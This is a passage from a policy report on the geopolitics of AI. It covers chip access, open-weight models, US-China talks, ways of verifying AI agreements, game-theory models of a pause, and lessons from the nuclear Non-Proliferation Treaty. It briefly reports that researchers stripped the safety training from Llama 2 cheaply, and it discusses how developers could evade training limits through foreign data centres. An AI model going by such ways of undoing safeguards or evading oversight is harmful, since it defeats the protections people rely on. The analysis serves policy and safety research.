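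The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* says American developers and the US government are acting against both methods that Chinese companies relied on, rented chips and distillation. If American companies try to prevent distillation by asking for proof of identity or hiding more of their models' reasoning, a start-up in Almaty or Bengaluru that has copied nothing will also find the models harder to use.

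### Published weights

Developers in at least five of the places discussed here have published the weights of their own models. France's Mistral released Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, in December 2025, after training it on about 3,000 Nvidia H200s. Developers in the UAE have published Falcon and K2 Think, India's Sarvam has published its models, and Russia's Sberbank has published versions of GigaChat. Chinese developers publish far more, and only their models come close to the best closed ones.

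A hacker looking for the strongest free model would choose a Chinese one. The Indian, Russian and Emirati releases make AI more useful in Hindi, Russian and Arabic but add little to what a dangerous user could already download. If the Chinese government stopped companies from publishing their best models, as it has considered doing, Mistral's releases would matter much more, and so would those of any European or joint project that reached the frontier and published its weights.

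The November rule also abolished an American export control on the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Diffusion Rule had created the control, but Commerce never enforced it. To stop a company from sending such weights abroad, Washington would now probably have to write to that company individually, as it did to Anthropic in June.

The routes differ in who can interrupt them and in what the recipient keeps afterwards.

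| Route | Who can interrupt it | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips abroad | Data centre owners, chip exporters and their governments | Models it has already trained |
| Smuggling chips | Sellers and customs officers, before delivery | The chips, until they fail or become obsolete |
| Distillation | The developer of the stronger model, by closing accounts | The answers and any model trained on them |
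| Publishing weights | The publisher, before release | The model, permanently |

A country that sides with Washington to get chips, as the UAE has, hosts data centres that may leak computing power to China. But the United States can find these data centres, because they stay in one place and use a lot of electricity, and it can withhold the new chips they need every few years. Kazakhstan will be in the same position if Ekibastuz fills with Nvidia processors, though its close partnerships with both Russia and China complicate matters.

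A country that builds and publishes its own models creates a different problem, because it can't take back a model that turns out to be dangerous. Anyone can get a copy without smuggling or deception, so the police have no offence to investigate. India and the EU still have good reasons to publish, since a published model is cheap to share with ministries and start-ups and no foreign government can cut off access to it.

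Hosting and publishing are connected, because developers need chips to train the models they publish. Once Moonshot has trained a model on rented chips in Southeast Asia and published it, a ban on renting can't stop that model from spreading, but it can delay the next one. Washington has no authority over what Chinese companies publish, so chip controls are its main way to slow Chinese open-weight models.

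### Hacking, biological weapons and the fear of being cut off

Commerce justifies the November rule partly by the danger that advanced AI will help hostile states develop weapons of mass destruction and carry out cyberattacks. Published models raise the same concern about criminals and terrorists. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can undo this training. Pranav Gade and colleagues reported in their 2023 paper *BadLlama* that they had removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

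Open models trail the best closed ones by several months. That gives defenders time to fix security flaws before attackers can download a model with similar hacking abilities, but only if the defenders can use the best closed models. The EU's cybersecurity agency waited months for access to Mythos, and many poorer countries may never get such a model. The best defensive tools available to them are open-weight models, which attackers can also use.

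A lag helps less against biological weapons, because a population cannot be vaccinated against a new pathogen in the days it takes a company to install a software patch. An attacker would still need laboratory skill and materials as well as a model's advice. OpenAI tested this risk in August 2025 by training its open-weight gpt-oss models to be as dangerous as possible. They were still weaker than its closed o3 model in biology and hacking, and only slightly better at biology than other open models. The best open models of late 2026 are far more capable, so that result gives little reassurance about them.

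Despite these dangers, models with published weights are valuable because nobody can switch them off. An Indian ministry that uses a model to answer citizens in Tamil, or a Kazakh hospital that uses one to summarise patients' records, has few other ways to get that security. The June order showed that even close American allies need it. A ban on open weights would leave those allies dependent on American or Chinese companies, while hackers and hostile governments would keep the copies they already had.

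Neither the ministry nor the hospital needs a model that can explain how to make a pathogen more infectious. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the data before training a set of models. The models performed about as well as usual on other subjects and resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on the missing material. They could still use dangerous information included in a prompt, and they had only 6.9 billion parameters. If the method works as well on large models, publishers in India, France or China could remove much of the biological danger without making their weights much less useful to the countries that rely on them.

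Filtering will not work nearly as well for hacking. A model finds a flaw in a hospital's software the same way whether its user wants to repair the flaw or exploit it, and India and the EU wanted Mythos for defence against hackers. Removing this ability from a published model would also make the model worse at ordinary programming. Countries that fear being cut off from the best defensive tools can get them from a company that checks its users, and accept the risk that the company's government will intervene. Or they can hope that someone publishes an equally good model, which attackers will also download on the same day.

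## What a US-China safety agreement would need from other countries

The United States and China have agreed to discuss the dangers of AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but not to limit what either builds. If they ever agree on limits, they will need other countries' help to enforce them. Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced chips that inspectors would have to count, and a company that wanted to escape the limits could train its model in Malaysia or Abu Dhabi.

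### Where the talks stand

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials first met in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. Two years later, after President Trump visited Beijing, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). They held the first session in September during trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

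Later that month Trump and Xi met at the White House and set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They could not agree on a name for the dialogue. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

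Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. The next session was due in November, but neither side appears to have announced by early December that it took place.

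Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the US rule on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect. They agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch "major military actions" on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In 2024, Biden and Xi had said only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding is broader but vaguer, and neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The two presidents plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

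These modest steps leave gaps that only other countries can fill. An incident could begin in a data centre in a country outside the channel. Rendall and colleagues warn that automated nuclear decisions might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" launch system as a precedent. Russia has made no promise in Shenzhen to either Washington or Beijing.

### How the two sides could check on each other

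Verification means checking that the other parties are keeping an agreement. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the UN's Scientific Advisory Board defines it for AI as independently confirming how developers trained a system, what it can do and whether they tested its safety properly. Training is the easiest of these to check from outside, because a large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity.

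Researchers disagree about how soon governments could verify an AI agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study for Oxford's Martin School, analyses several possible agreements. It uses pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics to make its conclusions more robust, according to IAPS, a think tank whose staff contributed. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make agreements credible without exposing state or company secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, 2025) is more cautious, concluding that the technology needs significant progress before governments could rely on it.

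In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian AI safety group, argue that physical access, such as inspections of data centres, can often replace technical tools that do not exist yet. This makes the consent of the countries that host these data centres more important in the early years of an agreement.

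A registry would give each chip an identity at the factory and record every later owner. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes starting with such a registry, then adding random audits and later security features on the chips themselves. The registry would naturally start with TSMC's production records, but China does not recognise Taiwan's government and would object to its signing a treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) solved a similar problem with Taiwan's reactors, which it has inspected for decades under an arrangement that includes the United States, although Taiwan is not a member. Inspectors would need access to factories in China to cover Huawei's chips.

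Inspectors would then visit data centres, compare the chips with the registry and look for signs of tampering. A big data centre needs a substation and large cooling equipment, so satellite images and electricity records could help inspectors find undeclared sites, but would not show what the computers there are doing.

Devices on the chips could show more about how they are used. Belfield describes a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the computation. Engineers could also attach separate monitoring devices to chips that lack such features. But China may not trust American devices. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in the H20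 chip. Nvidia denied building any. A device would probably be easier to accept if engineers from a third country made it and both superpowers could take it apart.

| Check | What it could reveal | Needed from chipmaking countries | Needed from countries with data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Missing or smuggled chips | Number every chip and report the first buyer | Report resales, transfers and scrapped chips |
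| Inspections | Undeclared chips and tampering | Open factories to inspectors | Admit inspectors at short notice |
| Satellites and power records | Large undeclared sites | Little | Share records of large grid connections |
| Devices on or beside chips | Unreported training runs | Build the features into new chips | Install the devices and let them report abroad |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects | Protect employees who report | Protect employees who report |

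### How many chips a secret training run would need

How much help the US and China would need from other countries depends on how small a dangerous training run can be. An Nvidia GB300 performs about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. If a training run uses 40 percent of that speed, the 35,000 chips that the US licensed for G42 in 2025 would take 33 days to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's frontier AI law.

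Developers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimate that the computing power needed falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a sixth of the chips would be enough to train an equally good model a year later. The table assumes two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, which matches the earlier estimate of 500,000 chips per gigawatt.

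| GB300 chips | Power | Time for 10^26 operations | Time to train an equally good model a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 12 MW | 193 days | 32 days |
| 35,000 | 70 MW | 33 days | 6 days |
| 100,000 | 200 MW | 12 days | 2 days |

A 200-megawatt site is hard to hide, but a 12-megawatt site looks much like an ordinary commercial data centre from above, so inspectors would have to rely more on the registry and local power companies.

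The threshold may be too high. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. A treaty that banned only larger runs would have allowed them. To hold capabilities steady, governments would have to divide the limit by six every year. After three years it would be about 4.6 × 10^23 operations, less than Sarvam used to pretrain its 105-billion-parameter model in India. Inspectors would then have to watch universities and start-ups as well as a few giant companies. Belfield expected the threshold to rise, which suits a law that requires extra tests only from the largest developers but not an agreement to stop progress. MIRI's researchers have drafted a treaty with a much lower limit, 10^24 operations, which 6,000 of these chips could reach in two days.

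The calculation covers only the final training run, not the experiments before it. A developer also needs training data, the best of which is often not public, and people who have trained large models before. A less experienced team would probably get less than 40 percent of the chips' speed. The yearly gain in efficiency comes from researchers running experiments on large clusters, so a treaty that stopped those experiments would slow it. A country without leading researchers benefits from the gain only when the methods leak or someone publishes them. With 35,000 chips, Abu Dhabi could repeat what other developers have done long before it could overtake them.

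### Third countries as a loophole

An American or Chinese developer that already had the researchers and methods would therefore be best placed to use a foreign data centre. If an agreement covered only data centres in the United States and China, such a developer could move its largest training runs abroad. Chinese developers already know how to do this, because they have rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia for years.

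Washington's November rule restricts those rentals, but it does nothing to reassure Beijing. American companies also operate large data centres in the UAE and elsewhere, and China has no legal authority over the chips in them. Beijing would presumably want inspectors there before it accepted limits at home. The Emirati government would have to agree to inspections, and so would European governments once a gigafactory was large enough to train a frontier model.

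For now, most host countries have a good reason to cooperate. The UAE, Kazakhstan and India all need a steady supply of new American chips, and Washington could withhold them from a country that sheltered a banned project. That threat will weaken as training becomes more efficient, because the chips already in a country will be enough. India's public pool includes 12,896 H100s. If they were all in one place and each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they would need about 224 days to reach 10^26 operations. A year later, with more efficient training, they could produce an equally good model in 37 days. India's chips are spread across about 15 companies, so this is not an immediate danger, but the number of possible loopholes could grow quickly.

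Published weights are harder to deal with because a developer can start from a downloaded model. The agreement would have to count the operations used to train the original model as well, and inspectors could do that only if they knew which model it was. Russia has few chips but much experience of adapting Chinese models, so starting from a published model would be the easier way for it to evade a limit.

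### A veto over the supply of chips

Governments that control a step in chipmaking could enforce an agreement or refuse to. Belfield compares the chip supply chain with the nuclear one and reports that many steps in making AI chips have one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each of the sensitive goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has 6 to 59. His proposed Secure Chips Agreement would let a country import the most advanced chips only if it regulated frontier AI to the standard set by a new international agency. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would all have to apply the rule, because any one of them could undermine it by selling to everyone.

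These governments could ask for something in return, such as votes in the agency or guaranteed access to the best models. They would also bear much of the cost, because a limit on training would probably reduce demand for the chips, memory and machines that their largest companies sell. Those companies would lobby against it.

The veto would be less useful for punishing a superpower that broke the agreement. The United States could retaliate against the Netherlands, and China already does without ASML's best machines. China may also object to letting countries friendly to the United States decide who gets chips. Suppliers would have the most influence before the agreement began, when both superpowers still needed them to join.

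Belfield's argument also assumes that the best models will keep needing more computing power. He acknowledges that large improvements in algorithms, or training spread across distant sites, would make his proposals much less compelling. Kaplan's figures suggest that better algorithms already account for much of the progress in AI. Chip suppliers therefore have more bargaining power now than they are likely to have in a few years.

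### Could outsiders be trusted inspectors?

Beijing would see an American inspector in a Chinese data centre as a spy, and Washington would see a Chinese inspector the same way. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that this distrust creates an opportunity for "technological swing states", countries with technical skill and ties to both superpowers. The paper's cases are South Korea, Singapore and India.

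Even a model's developers cannot fully explain why it gives a particular answer, so Tran argues that governments have to rely on institutions that test, audit and certify models. Medicine regulators similarly approve drugs on the evidence of trials without always knowing how the drugs work. If the US and China cannot check each other's claims, a third country whose institutions both trust can check those claims and gain influence over the rules. Tran identifies three strategies for other countries: delaying commitments while hedging, aligning with one side on selected issues, and acting as a go-between for rival sets of rules.

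Only the go-between strategy would help much with verification. A government that deliberately keeps its position vague gains room to bargain, but the superpowers would want predictable inspectors. South Korea, India and Singapore are not obviously neutral. South Korea and India have joined Pax Silica, and Samsung and SK hynix sell memory for the data centres that Korean inspectors would visit. Singapore is on Washington's list of places where chips may be diverted to China.

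Other countries have brought the two sides together. India persuaded the US and China to endorse its summit declaration, and in 2025 Singapore hosted American and Chinese researchers who agreed on priorities for AI safety research. Organising a meeting is much easier than inspecting a data centre, but it is a sensible place to start.

Britain has more experience of testing models than most countries. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, tomsmilton proposes that Britain specialise in verification, and points out that its AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to get Mythos for safety testing. But the institute depends on Anthropic's goodwill, as the release of Mythos 5.1 showed. Britain is also a close American ally, so China would probably accept British methods more readily than British inspectors.

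Few other countries have given their testing bodies firm powers. Schwab and colleagues find that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions in twenty jurisdictions are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the twenty imposes a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. Almost every evaluation body lacks the power to act on what it finds, though this may matter less under a treaty. IAEA inspectors cannot punish anyone either, but they have a legal right to enter declared sites, and the agency reports violations to its member states and the UN Security Council. AI inspectors would need the same right of entry, which no middle power can grant for an American or Chinese data centre.

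An agency with inspectors from many countries is more plausible than a single trusted country doing the inspections. Governments can already reject individual IAEA inspectors. If an AI agency allowed this too, China could refuse a British inspector and accept a Singaporean or Brazilian one. But the inspections would be worthless if either superpower could refuse everyone with the necessary skills, so the agency would have to train many more specialists than it expected to use.

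### When a pause serves a state's own interest

What other countries contribute matters only if the US and China would both rather stop than race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to identify when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in each state's own interest. Critics of a moratorium usually argue that it would never be in a state's interest, because a state that stopped would fall behind one that continued.

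In the model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. A state that pauses is perfectly safe. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of its system, which harms both states equally. A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (none) to 1 (winner takes all). A catastrophe costs C, which can be larger than 1. A state's expected payoff is

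P × [s − (1 − s)C] + (1 − P) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

where P is its chance of winning, s is the chance that its own victory would be safe, and r is the chance that its rival's would be. Both s and r are 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. The chance of winning depends on which state is ahead, by how much, and how uncertain the technology is. A state also improves its chance by racing while its rival pauses.

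Suppose the two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (0.1 on the paper's scale). A state whose rival pauses can raise its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent by racing. The paper's formulas imply that it should still pause if the harm from a catastrophe would exceed about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. If the rival races, that threshold rises to about 8.9 times the value of a safe win.

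Below 1.6, both states race, an outcome the paper calls Preemption. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does (Safe Harmony). Between these values, each state wants to pause only if it expects the other to do the same (Trust). Reliable inspectors could make the difference between a pause and a race in Trust, but they would be useless in Preemption, because each state would race even if it knew the other had stopped.

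The results change if one state is well ahead. If the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning when both make the same choice, the laggard can raise its own chance from 10 to 33 percent by racing while the leader pauses. It will do so unless a catastrophe would be more than about 3.7 times as bad as a safe win would be good. The leader prefers to pause, even against a racing rival, once that ratio passes about 1. Between 1 and 3.7, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which the paper calls Subversion. Washington often fears that China would behave like this laggard.

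More uncertainty makes a pause easier because racing improves a state's chances less. If uncertainty doubles to 0.2, the two values for evenly matched states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. A smaller winner's advantage also makes a pause easier. The superpowers could reduce that advantage by promising to share the benefits of advanced AI, and chip suppliers could have a similar effect by making it harder for a state that cheats to pull ahead quickly.

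The model omits that real governments choose repeatedly, disagree about the danger, and answer to voters and companies. When both states pause in the model, one still eventually wins safely, so the model describes a delay for safety better than a permanent ban. It also has only two players, and according to the paper, a pause would probably become harder as more states gain the capacity to build superintelligence. A joint frontier AI model of the kind Leicht proposes would create another party with that capacity, so its members would have to decide in advance whether to stop if the superpowers did.

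The paper argues that a moratorium is becoming more likely because people increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger. Its evidence includes a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, signed by over 30,000 people, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity. These are reasonable signs of changing opinion, but in the model governments make the choice. Trump's reluctance to accept new guardrails suggests that he still puts more weight on winning.

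### Could middle powers start without the superpowers?

In *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Amadori and colleagues propose that middle powers start an agreement without waiting for the superpowers to cooperate. Its members would restrict dangerous AI research at home and stop exporting AI-related materials and services to countries outside the agreement. As more countries joined, the coalition might eventually become strong enough to deter even the United States and China.

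The plan uses the chokepoints described above and has the same weakness. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to confront the United States, which protects them, and a coalition without them would have little to withhold. If they stayed united, they could harm the American AI industry more than the Chinese one, which already works without their best products. In that case, Washington would see the agreement as favoring China.

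The 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines is not an encouraging precedent. Canada led the negotiations, but the United States, China and Russia never joined. The ban still did some good, because every country that gave up its landmines made its own fields safer. A ban on superintelligence would achieve much less without the United States and China, the only two countries close to building it.

Even a widely supported treaty can leave out the countries that matter. Schwab and colleagues report that eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped to negotiate its 2024 convention on AI. None was from Africa, South Asia, South-East Asia or continental East Asia, so neither China nor India took part. Schwab and colleagues conclude that middle powers acting individually cannot write binding treaties for frontier laboratories, but can build the machinery that such treaties will need.

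Other countries could start building the means to verify an agreement without approval from Washington or Beijing. The EU could let foreign inspectors practise at an AI gigafactory, South Korea could number its memory chips, and the UAE could open G42's tracking system to independent testing. If an accident suddenly persuaded both governments that they needed an agreement, this work would shorten the wait for one.

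### What the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty teaches

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the best-known case of many states agreeing to give up a technology that a few would keep. Ireland first proposed the idea at the United Nations in 1958, and the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution in 1961. The United States and the Soviet Union then wrote most of the text. An outside country can put an agreement on the agenda but may have little control over its terms.

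The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised five nuclear-armed states. The other signatories promised not to build nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Other countries would face a similar bargain over AI if Washington and Beijing kept their frontier models and asked everyone else not to build any. They would probably have to register their chips, admit inspectors and stop publishing the weights of the most powerful models, and they would want reliable access to the superpowers' models in exchange.

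The nuclear bargain shows that suppliers can later restrict access that was promised. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and tightened their rules without asking the countries that bought from them. An AI treaty would need to say what happens if a supplier cuts off a member that has kept its promises, as the United States did to its allies in June 2026. The international agency could, for example, keep copies of the models in data centres it controlled, so that members could still use them without getting the weights.

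States that refuse to join a treaty can also do well. India never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, objecting that it divided the world into countries that were allowed nuclear weapons and countries that were not. India tested more weapons in 1998, and in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted it from the ban on civilian nuclear trade. Indian officials would probably make the same objection to an AI treaty that reserved frontier models for two countries, and they have reason to think they could benefit from refusing to join.

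A government that gave up a frontier AI project would be wise to ask for more than assurances, such as chips or a share in the developers it agreed not to compete with. Kazakhstan and Ukraine both surrendered the Soviet warheads on their territory in the 1990s and received assurances that Russia, the United States and Britain would not attack them. Kazakhstan has prospered as a partner of all the major powers, but Russia invaded Ukraine despite its assurances.

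Before 1991, IAEA inspectors mostly visited sites that governments had declared, and they missed a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The IAEA responded by drawing up an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but countries can decline to sign it. An AI agreement would have to include the right to visit undeclared sites from the start, since a small data centre is easier to hide than a uranium enrichment plant.

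*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares the agency's methods one by one with those available for AI. The comparison is hardest where the nuclear system relies on physics. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that figure has barely changed in decades. But if AI training continues to become six times more efficient each year, the number of chips that inspectors must account for will shrink just as fast. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that experts often misjudge what a system can do.

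The non-nuclear states also gave up their best means of pressure when they agreed to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely in 1995. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, so they could have demanded more disarmament before renewing it. They accepted further promises instead, and the five nuclear-armed members still have their weapons. If an AI treaty expired every two or three years, excluded powers could refuse to renew it until they received the access they had been promised. The superpowers might accept such a short term because they would have to rewrite the limits on computing power that often anyway.
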